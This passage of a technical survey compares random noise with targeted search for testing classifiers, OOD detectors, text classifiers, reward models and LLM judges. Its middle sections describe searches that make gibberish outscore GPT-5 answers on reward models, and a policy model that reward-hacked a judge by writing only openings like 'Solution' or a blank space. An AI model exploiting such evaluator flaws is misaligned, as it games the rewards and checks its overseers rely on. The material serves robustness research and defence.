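Some of these errors came from overlap between the class lists. Places includes hayfields, for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others came from individual pictures that contained an ImageNet object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

Such errors penalise the better classifier. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a roadside pole with high confidence, which the test counted as a false positive. ResNet-50, a weaker network, missed the pole and got credit for rejecting the image because its confidence was low. Another photograph showed a flying fox with oranges in the background. The transformer correctly recognised the oranges but was marked wrong, while ResNet-50 was marked right because it had low confidence in its incorrect prediction, "squirrel monkey".

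When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the transformer's false positive rate, measured with the detector set to accept 95% of ordinary images, fell by 25.6 percentage points with plain confidence as the score and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis method. The contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse and the Mahalanobis method's advantage look smaller. At the same setting, even a perfect detector would have had a false positive rate of about 54% on the original sample.

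The people who checked the photographs for NINCO saw a classifier's five best guesses beside each one as a reminder of the 1,000 classes. They left out any doubtful image and looked up difficult cases, such as whether an elephant seal is a sea lion. They conclude that software can't do this checking for a difficult test set, because a program that could reliably remove the known objects would already have solved the problem being tested.

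The mistake can also lie in the detector's training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector on scanned documents and measured an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. The test counted memos as OOD, but the classifier and detector had both been trained on memos, so accepting them was correct. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 91.1%. Balachandran proposes a quick check for this mistake. If a simple classifier trained with the labels separates the supposedly unknown class almost perfectly, but detectors that don't use the labels perform badly, the class has probably leaked into the training data. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

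### Can an OOD detector do the checking?

Each automatic check above measures a proxy for validity, such as how easily an autoencoder can reconstruct an image. Li and colleagues argue that their objection to softmax confidence applies to OOD detection as a whole. Feature-based detectors, for example, measure whether an image has unusual features, not whether it came from a different source.

They support the argument by testing a best case, training a simple linear classifier to separate ordinary from OOD images using labelled features of both. It couldn't fully separate the harder sets. With features from the largest model they tried, which had been trained on images from across the internet, its AUROC was still more than 5% short of perfect. They treat this as a limit for every method that uses those features, although a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better. Real detectors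 did worse still, mainly because they can't identify in advance which features matter for the images they will receive. Choosing the best features for one OOD set improved the Mahalanobis method by more than ten points on average, but features that helped on one set could reduce performance on another.

Better density models don't remove the difficulty. Suppose ordinary data follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data rejects values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, rejects only high values and reaches 92.1%. It does better because the OOD data happen to lie on the high side, a fact nobody could learn from the ordinary data.

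The best reply to the claim that such detectors are no use is that a detector can be useful without answering the right question in every case. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on recordings of brain activity. As Li and colleagues would predict, softmax confidence didn't separate ordinary from OOD recordings well. A score from a generative model did, and the classifier's accuracy on the OOD recordings was close to chance, so rejecting them would have prevented many errors. On ordinary recordings, confidence was still a good guide to accuracy, while the generative score gave little information about it. The study therefore recommends using the generative score to detect OOD recordings and confidence to predict accuracy on the rest. These results don't show that the same score would work on photographs, where Li and colleagues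 found that a modern diffusion model failed badly.

A tester who checks one generator's output has an advantage over the designer of a detector, because the tester has samples of exactly the kind of input to be checked. People can label a few hundred of them as valid or invalid, and a classifier can learn from those labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that detectors trained on labelled OOD data tend to do better than others, provided that the labels are accurate and cover the data well. Li and colleagues found that such training can generalize poorly. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. A checker trained on one generator's mistakes may fail in the same way on another's,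 so each new generator would need some new labels.

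## Does the contrast hold for text classifiers and reward models?

Tests with meaningless text take little effort and expose many failures in text classifiers, which sort writing into classes such as positive and negative film reviews. Failures in reward models, which score a language model's responses, can be harder to find this way. Random text almost never fooled two reward models, but a search for text that would fool them succeeded nearly every time.

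### What counts as noise in text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list. The list for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens. A tester can add 0.01 to a pixel value but can't make such a small change to a token. The smallest change to a text replaces, inserts or removes one token, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The network converts each token to an embedding, a vector of numbers, so the tester can still use a gradient to estimate which token to change, but then has to run the changed text to check.

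The closest match to uniform noise in text is a sequence of tokens, each drawn independently and uniformly at random. About 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ sequences of 2,048 tokens are possible, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Shuffling the words of a real sentence preserves its mix of words, as shuffling pixels preserves an image's mix of colours. Deleting words shortens the text but keeps the remaining words in order. Both methods can preserve much of the meaning, since a review that contains "thrilling" is probably positive whatever the order of its words.

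### Deleting words until nothing sensible is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a method called input reduction. It deletes the least important word, checks that the model still gives the same answer, and repeats until any further deletion would change the answer. The importance of word i is the confidence lost without it:

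$$g(x_i) = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{-i})$$

Here y is the model's original answer and x₋ᵢ is the text without word i. Feng and colleagues estimated this quantity from the gradient, which avoids running the model once for every word. They also tried several deletions at each step to find the shortest text that left the answer unchanged.

In one example, the model reads a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The method reduces the question to "did", and the model still gives the correct answer, while its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The method deletes "Broncos" first. The question is then unanswerable because the paragraph describes two teams, but the model's confidence stays at about 0.9.

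The next table covers three tasks. People's scores are percentages, except for questions about a paragraph, where they measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. For sentence pairs, the ranges cover the three possible relations. The last column gives results for models that Feng and colleagues trained further to be uncertain about reduced texts.

| Task | People's score, full text | People's score, reduced text | Words left | Words left after further training |
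|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Relation between two sentences | 55.4–76.4 | 27.7–60.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The models were right about all the examples shown to people, and reduction preserves a model's answer, so they were still right on reduced examples that people mostly got wrong. When only "did" was left of the question, the model probably kept its answer because the paragraph alone suggested it and nothing in training had taught the model to lose confidence when the question disappeared. The result therefore doesn't show that the model relied on "did" in the full question. The further training hardly affected accuracy on ordinary texts.

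Input reduction is a targeted method because the model's output determines each deletion. People saw little difference between its results and those of random deletion. They preferred the reduced text to one that had lost the same number of words at random between 42% and 62% of the time. This comparison didn't measure how often the model would have kept its answer on the randomly shortened texts, so it doesn't show how much the search contributed.

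### Shuffled sentences

Shuffling words needs no search. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested it on six two-class tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They used only examples that a classifier had labelled correctly, so accuracy before shuffling was 100%. They also balanced the two classes, so guessing would give 50%. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. The table averages results over three classifiers (BERT and two related networks) and ten shuffles.

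| Task | Accuracy after shuffling | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Does the sentence follow from a passage? | 75.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Is the review positive? | 84.0% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Does the text answer the question? | 89.4% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

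The score for grammar was 50.7% because the classifiers correctly labelled nearly all the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, but were still scored against the original labels. The same networks can therefore detect shuffling when their task requires it.

To find out what the review classifier relied on, Pham and colleagues identified the most important word in each review that it labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions. They did this by hiding words and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. About 57% of these most important words appeared in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. When the word was positive, the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the reviews.

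The question-answering classifier relied on words shared by the question and the text. Pham and colleagues found that 15 of its 144 attention heads (the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another) matched similar words regardless of their position. Switching these off cut accuracy on unshuffled examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%.

A classifier that keeps its answer on a shuffled review may be right, since a person might also recognise the opinion. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, checked their inputs with people. They destroyed sentences in nine ways, including sorting the words alphabetically and replacing half of them with random tokens. People called 94% of the shuffled sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the originals. People who tried to reconstruct the destroyed texts found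 the correct label 35% of the time on the task of relating two sentences, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A RoBERTa classifier kept its original answer on 79% of the shuffled sentences, and it averaged 94.6% confidence across all nine kinds of destruction.

Some of the nine methods used the classifier's gradient to choose which words to change, but they were less effective than reordering the words. Randomly replacing the least important half of the words left 63% of the answers unchanged, and deleting that half left 69% unchanged. This isn't evidence against targeted methods in general, because reordering preserves every word and the others remove half of them. But a classifier that already fails on 79% of shuffled sentences leaves little room for a targeted search to find more failures.

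A confidence threshold rejected only 58% of the destroyed texts on this task. When Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" class and trained on such texts, the classifier caught 97%, and its accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 87.3% to 85.4%.

These results also depend on the choice of tasks. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that various language tasks outside GLUE do require word order. A classifier trained on such a task would be more likely to detect shuffling, as the grammar classifiers did.

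### What a reward model is

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, its estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. They then use its scores to train a language model, which learns to write responses that score highly. A reward model has no fixed list of classes, so it isn't strictly a classifier, but it learns to judge which of two responses is better. According to Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, the scores usually follow the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B score r_A and r_B, the estimated probability that people prefer A is

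$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

A reward model's scores for two responses are converted to a preference probability by a two-class softmax, so only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 2 gives an 88% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a difference of 16 gives near certainty. A score of +17 therefore means little without the score of another response to the same prompt. Gibberish should score below any sensible response to that prompt.

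For very short responses, a tester can try every possibility. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models ranked the tokens quite differently, even though their developers had trained them for similar purposes. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, trying every response takes 128,000 queries for one-token responses and 16 billion for two-token responses. For longer responses, the tester has to sample or search.

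### Gibberish that beats good answers

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared random text with text found by a search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The 100 prompts asked for facts, opinions, stories and random choices. Each prompt had one reference answer from GPT-5, eight sequences of 2,048 uniformly random tokens, and eight responses from each version of the search.

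The search uses a second language model, the attack model, to write a response to each prompt. A fixed code replaces every token of the response with another, which turns it into gibberish, and the reward model scores the result. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attack model to produce more of whatever scored well. Without the code, the search would stay close to readable text, which is what a language model normally writes. One version of the code matches tokens that have the same number in two different models' token lists, and the other randomly reorders a single list. The method needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

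Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second Skywork reward model, built on the Qwen3-8B language model. "Wins" is the share of responses that scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

| Responses | Llama-based model: mean score | Wins | Qwen-based model: mean score | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
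| Search, two token lists | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Search, one reordered list | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response repeats strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75 on the Llama-based reward model, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. The published examples are plainly gibberish. The attack model could in principle have learned to undo the code and write real sentences, in which case a high score would have been weaker evidence of a flaw in the reward model.

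The same pattern appeared with adversarial noise on MNIST, where a detector rejected every noise image but accepted an altered version of each one. The consequences may be worse for a reward model, because its scores are used to train a language model, and that training is also a search for whatever outputs score highly.

### Would more noise have found it?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model doesn't simply favour unfamiliar text, and that the search was essential to finding the failure. Their figures strongly support this for uniformly random tokens. On the Llama-based model, the lowest of the eight random scores for a prompt averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.64, so the average GPT-5 answer is more than 30 standard deviations above the average random response. Even millions of extra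 draws would be unlikely to match the GPT-5 answer's score on a typical prompt.

Noise can still outscore a GPT-5 answer that scored badly. The 1.0% on the Qwen-based model is eight responses out of 800. Because random responses to the same prompt get such similar scores, these eight probably come from very few prompts, and could even be all eight responses to one prompt. They may have won as much because of the GPT-5 answer's low score as because of the noise itself.

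Before any training, the attack model's reordered text was also a kind of noise, since it didn't depend on the reward model. It averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, far below uniform tokens, but it beat the GPT-5 answer in nine of 800 cases, while uniform tokens never did. Nine wins are too few to say much about the rate, and they too may come from a handful of prompts. But they do show that a win rate of zero for one kind of random text doesn't carry over to another.

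Uniform noise also lacks repetition, the most obvious feature of the successful texts. A text of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from a list of 128,000 would contain only about 16 pairs of matching tokens on average, whereas the search's texts repeat the same few strings over and over. A tester could draw a handful of random tokens and repeat them in random order, which takes no more compute than uniform noise. The tester should also vary the length, because with the two-list code on the Llama-based model, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about +7 on average, and the full 2,048 scored above +30.

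The search also used far more queries than the noise did. The final comparison used 800 responses of each kind, but the search had already scored many others in training. A single pass over its 10,000 training prompts, with eight responses to each, takes 80,000 queries. A fair comparison would give noise as many queries as the search, spread over several kinds of random text. It would also let the tester pick the random texts that scored best on the training prompts and try them on the 100 test prompts, since the search could learn from its training prompts too. It would report wins for each prompt, so that readers could check whether a few weak reference answers accounted for them all.

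Noise would probably win more often in such a comparison than it did here, but it seems unlikely to match a search that beat the GPT-5 answer on all 800 attempts.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

Developers also use language models as judges. In the simplest case, the judge receives a question, the correct answer and a response, and labels the response correct or incorrect. That makes it a two-class classifier, and it misclassifies some of the inputs that are easiest to produce.

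In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident while training a language model with a judge's decisions as the reward. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution", which the judge accepted. They then gave ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, to various judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted them. "Worst" is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set.

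| Judge | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained as a judge) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B (trained on empty openings) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models are all from 2024 and 2025. Claude did worst on a blank space, which it accepted as the answer to 57.7% of one set of mathematics problems. Testers should include a blank space deliberately, as they should a black image, because a generator of long random sequences will never produce one.

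To train Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The added sentences included none of the ten test responses. The judge's prompt also made a difference. When the researchers removed the question and left only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero.

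A search doesn't always find more faults than a simple test. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used judges to train a language model on mathematics problems. With one judge they had trained themselves, the language model learned to write a single symbol or long gibberish instead of an answer. With another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it didn't learn to do this. They then tried fixed meaningless answers on 471 problems, and this second judge accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish. Huang and colleagues suggest that the language model was too weak to exploit the fault. Correct answers also earned rewards in that training, so it was a weaker search than one that can produce only gibberish.

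Five of the 16 judges in their test accepted none of the gibberish, and the others accepted up to 20.8% of it. Two judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning accepted at most 0.2% of the gibberish and the empty symbols. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of the empty symbols here, although it did very badly in Zhao and colleagues' test. The two groups used different problems and instructions, so a judge's result applies to the whole set-up, not just to the model.

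Adding a few relevant words can also make meaningless text more effective at fooling a model. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) inserted the words of a search query into passages to test whether systems would rate them as relevant. Against programs that find and rank documents, the insertions worked best at the start of random or scrambled passages, but they mostly failed against language-model judges. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that query words misled language models more in real but irrelevant passages than in passages of random words.

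A judge's score is harder to interpret when the question is the meaningless part. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) tested questions that had their words shuffled, were replaced with random text, or came from unrelated material. The baseline judge's average rating of the answers fell from 65 to 49. Part of the remaining score may be deserved, because some answering systems detected that they couldn't answer the question.

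A more recent system did well on random damage. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, changed random characters in 545 short answers by students and marked them with a scorer built on GPT-5 models, which gives marks from 1 to 5. The average mark fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 with 30% of the characters changed, when a person could still just about read the text. It fell to 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%, as the answers became close to random strings. Repeating an answer twice lowered the average mark to 2.82, although earlier scoring systems had often rewarded such padding. Walsh and Ivan didn't search for high-scoring gibberish, and the Skywork models also gave random text low scores.

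## When is random noise the better use of a testing budget?

Testing a noise image takes one run of the classifier and often reveals no failure. A targeted search may need hundreds or thousands of runs to make one image, but that image is more likely to cause a failure. Which method finds more failures on the same budget depends mainly on how often noise causes them, which a tester can estimate with a small trial.

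### The break-even hit rate

Take one run of the classifier on one input, known as a forward pass, as the unit of cost. A noise test with a hit rate of p finds p failures per unit on average. A search that costs c units and succeeds with probability s finds s/c. Noise is therefore the better buy when

$$p > \frac{s}{c}$$

Computing a gradient takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so each step of a gradient search takes as long as about three forward passes, and a 200-step search takes as long as about 600. Random noise breaks even at a hit rate of 1/600, or about 0.17%, if the search always succeeds, and at half that rate if the search succeeds half the time.

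Hein and colleagues tested both plain noise and a 200-step search for adversarial noise. With normal training on CIFAR-10, 81.8% of the plain noise got past the detector, so the search needed almost 500 times as much compute per failure. On MNIST, none of the plain noise got past, so only the search was worth running.

A tester can first try 6,000 noise images, which use as much of the budget as ten such searches. At the break-even rate, these images would contain ten failures on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000. If none turns up, the search is almost certainly the better use of the budget, provided it works on this classifier.

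Some methods also cost something before the first test. If preparation costs F units out of a budget of B, the break-even hit rate falls to

$$\frac{s}{c}\left(1 - \frac{F}{B}\right)$$

Suppose training a generative model takes as much compute as 10 million passes. With a budget of 11 million passes, the break-even rate falls from 0.17% to 0.015%, but with a budget of a billion it hardly changes. c is higher when the tester can't access the classifier's weights. SPOOF needs only the classifier's outputs, but it used 50,000 queries per class, so noise would need fewer queries at any hit rate above 0.002%.

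Checking the images from a generative model also uses some of the budget. If two people spend five seconds each on an image, a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second could run 10,000 passes in those ten seconds. Even if people's time costs no more than the computer's, finding one image with the 600-pass search and checking it then takes the equivalent of 10,600 passes. For SINVAD's house numbers, where people confirmed only about six errors in 100 images, that would be about 177,000 passes per confirmed error.

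Static can't reveal a misread 5, so a search for one should be compared with random codes from the same generator. Apparent failures from random codes need the same checking as those from the search. If people confirm the same share of both, the checking effort cancels out and the break-even rate is again s/c, but the choice between the two methods matters much less. If one random code in 1,000 produces an apparent failure, each failure takes 11,000 units to find and check, compared with 10,600 for the search.

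The formula counts each failure separately, even when many come from the same fault. If a classifier accepts a thousand images of random noise, all of those failures may have the same cause, and the tester would then learn very little from the last 990.

### What a clean result proves

A noise test estimates how often a classifier fails on a stated distribution. For example, ViM on the ConvNeXt accepted two of 400 single-colour images, a rate of about 0.5% (95% confidence interval 0.06% to 1.8%). A search shows that a failure exists, but its success rate doesn't indicate how often such inputs would occur by chance.

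A noise test that finds nothing still limits the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 400 clean draws, the limit is about 0.75%. A detector that accepted 1% of the images would reject all 400 draws less than 2% of the time.

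The same formula gives the number of draws needed to find a rare failure. A tester needs about 3 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, which takes 50 minutes at 1,000 images a second. Finding a one-in-a-billion failure with the same probability would take 35 days.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester drew from, so 400 images of uniform noise without a failure put no limit on failures with dark images. It also requires independent draws. The 400 black images in the unit tests count as one draw because resizing makes them identical. The 800 random texts that never beat GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based reward model covered only 100 prompts, with eight texts each. If the texts for a prompt tend to win or lose together, the 800 texts count as little more than 100 draws, and the limit rises from about 0.4% to about 3%.

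A failed search gives no such limit, because a search doesn't draw from a fixed distribution and may simply have been too weak.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) discusses the same problem for fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs automatically. Even a year of fuzzing without a failure doesn't prove that none exists. However, a tester can estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new, using methods ecologists developed to estimate how many species they have missed. A standard estimate of this chance is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of individuals examined.

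In a noise test, the "species" could be the classes to which the classifier confidently assigns noise images. Suppose 10,000 images produce 40 such classes, five of them only once. The chance that the next image adds a new class is then about 5 in 10,000, so more noise of the same kind is unlikely to be worth much.

This estimate assumes that the tester draws every input in the same way. Many fuzzers don't, because they use earlier results to choose later inputs. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with a guided fuzzer, for a total running time of 8.2 months, and found that they still became more accurate as the fuzzer ran more inputs. But the estimates cover only what that fuzzer would find, and a different search might find more.

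### Random and systematic testing of ordinary programs

Software engineers have compared random testing with more systematic methods for decades. One such method, partition testing, divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should handle alike and tests at least one input from each. In early experiments, it revealed only slightly more errors than random testing. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2014) asked how much longer a systematic test can take before random testing becomes the better choice. Their 2015 paper, *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, added simulations and a method that combines the two approaches.

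Their model assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and that the program always treats the same input the same way. It divides the inputs into k groups. In each group, either every input triggers the same error or none triggers an error, and nobody knows in advance which groups contain errors. Random testing draws from all inputs with equal probability, so it may hit the same group many times. Each random test uses one unit of the budget. The idealised systematic method picks an untested group at random each time, but each test uses c units because the method has to analyse the program first.

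One goal is to check a share x of all inputs as quickly as possible, where an input counts as checked once the tester has tried any member of its group. (Böhme and Paul call x the "degree of confidence", which is unrelated to a classifier's confidence.) If all groups are the same size, then after n units of time the two methods have on average checked

$$\text{random: } 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n \qquad\qquad \text{systematic: } \frac{n}{ck}$$

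With 100 groups and c = 2, random testing has checked 55% of the inputs after 80 units, while the systematic method has checked 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units. After that, the systematic method leads because most random tests land in groups that earlier tests have already checked.

For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul prove that random testing is faster on average once c exceeds about

$$\frac{1}{e\,x\,(1-x)}$$

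where e is about 2.718. For x = 90% this limit is 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic method that takes more than 41 milliseconds per test will on average reach 90% later than random testing. A faster systematic method doesn't necessarily win, because the limit is a loose one. With groups of equal size, random testing is already ahead at 26 milliseconds. For x = 99% the limit is 37, but in the simulations the systematic method never won with a cost above 7.

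The results are quite different when the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time and the errors lie in tiny groups. In one simulation, a few of the 1,000 groups took up most of the input space, while more than half took up a few millionths of it or less each. Random testing found fewer than three of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors in the same total time.

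Böhme and Paul's combined method starts with random tests and switches when the expected time to reach a new group exceeds c. With equal groups and c = 5, it switches once random testing has reached 80% of the groups. In the simulations, the combined method did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat both.

Most image classifiers satisfy the assumptions about inputs, since the number of possible images is finite and the same image normally gets the same answer. But classifiers have no equivalent of the ideal systematic method, because nobody can list the regions where a classifier fails. Böhme and Paul also exclude methods that look for just one failing input, such as gradient search, so the 41-millisecond limit doesn't apply to adversarial noise.

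The share of inputs checked is also a poor goal for images, because nearly all possible images are static. If a classifier treated all static alike, a single noise image would "check" almost the whole input space. Böhme and Paul recognise the same problem in programs that read structured files, where nearly every random string is invalid. They suggest having both methods generate only valid inputs. For a classifier, decoding random codes with a generative model comes close to this.

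The simulation with tiny groups is the closest match to fooling inputs, which may be common enough for a search to find but too rare for random noise to hit. The switching rule is also useful for classifiers, since a tester can start with noise and change to a search when new kinds of failure become rare.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Coverage-guided fuzzing is meant to make random changes more productive. In conventional software, the fuzzer alters an input at random and keeps the result if it runs code that no earlier input reached. A typical image classifier runs the same code for every image, so testers instead measure how much of the network's internal behaviour the inputs have triggered.

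Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. This approach rests on the assumption that inputs with greater coverage are more likely to reveal errors. They list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. Computing time matters too, because some measures of coverage take far longer to compute than the classifier's answer.

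*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compares seven measures of coverage on four image datasets. Its fuzzer starts with images that the network labels correctly and applies changes such as fog, blur or a shift in brightness. If the network's answer becomes wrong, the fuzzer saves the image as a failure. If the answer is still right but coverage has increased, the fuzzer adds the changed image to the queue for further changes. It discards the rest. The study tested every combination of measure, dataset and three ways of choosing the next image from the queue, which made 84 runs of 15,000 rounds each.

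The table shows the running times for three of the measures. A unit here is part of the network, not a unit of cost.

| Measure | What raises coverage | Average time | Time on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | Features further from the average for the image's class | 2.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Neuron coverage | A unit's output passes a threshold for the first time | 18.6 hours | 40 hours |
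| k-multisection coverage | A unit's output enters a new section of its usual range, which has 1,500 sections | 52.5 hours | 156 hours |

To see whether the failures were useful, Vekariya and colleagues retrained the networks on the failures found with one measure and tested them on failures found with the others. Average accuracy rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, with only small differences between the measures. The starting figure is low because the fuzzer had selected images that the original networks got wrong, so the gain exaggerates how much the networks would improve on ordinary foggy or blurred photographs. The small differences matter more for choosing a measure. The slowest measure takes about 25 times as long as the fastest, so it would have to find about 25 times as many useful failures per round to justify the extra time, and the retraining results don't suggest that it does.

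The choice of which images to change made more difference. The rule in an earlier tool, TensorFuzz, favours images that the fuzzer has changed recently, and it produced failures from only 7% of the available images. Vekariya and colleagues' rule, which limits how often the fuzzer can return to the same original, produced failures from 78%. On CIFAR-100, retraining raised accuracy on the failures by 84 points with their rule and by 24 with the TensorFuzz rule. Retraining with the TensorFuzz rule also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 43 points, presumably because so many of the failures were variations on the same few images.

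All 84 combinations used some measure of coverage, so they don't show whether coverage is better than no guidance. Vekariya and colleagues report that when the developers of DeepHunter, another fuzzer, tried picking images from the queue at random, this raised coverage less and found fewer failures than their own rule. That result supports choosing images carefully, but it doesn't show that coverage is a good guide. A direct comparison would give unguided random changes the same number of hours, which would allow more rounds because the fuzzer wouldn't have to compute coverage.

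### Estimating rare failures

Some methods combine the strengths of noise and search by looking for failures in a directed way while still estimating how often they occur by chance. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, then corrects for the difference from the original distribution p:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

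The bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that is a million times as likely under q as under p therefore counts as a millionth of a failure.

In the earlier example, the photograph's label changes only if Gaussian noise moves it at least five standard deviations towards a flat boundary, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. A tester who knows the direction of the boundary can shift the centre of the noise five standard deviations that way, so that about half of the draws fail. To correct for the shift, each failure gets a weight of e^(12.5 − 5t), where t is how far the draw moves the photograph towards the boundary, in standard deviations. With 1,000 draws, the estimate is typically within about 8% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 600 million draws to be as accurate.

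However, the tester has to know roughly where the failures are. If there is another boundary in a different direction, the shifted noise will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low, with nothing to warn the tester. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, reduce this risk by first using limits on the network's outputs to calculate a region that must contain every failure. They then use importance sampling to estimate how much of that region consists of failures. In deep networks, the calculated region can become too loose to help, as can the guaranteed limits on confidence.

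Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argue that importance sampling works poorly in many dimensions and instead use multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Multilevel splitting needs a score for how close an input is to failing, such as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, which reaches 0 when the answer changes.

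1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution.
2. Keep the 10% that are closest to failing, and make the lowest score among them the new threshold.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy at random in many small steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold. An acceptance rule keeps the copies distributed as the original inputs above the threshold would be.
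5. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the inputs fail.

The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares at each level. If each of six levels keeps 10% of its inputs and 29% of the inputs at the last level fail, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or about 3 in 10 million.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The test set has 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and earlier work had proved that 172 of them can fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, while 10 billion plain random draws missed the eight rarest. Both methods correctly found no failures for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. The time comparison is unfair to plain sampling for common failures, where a few thousand draws would have been enough.

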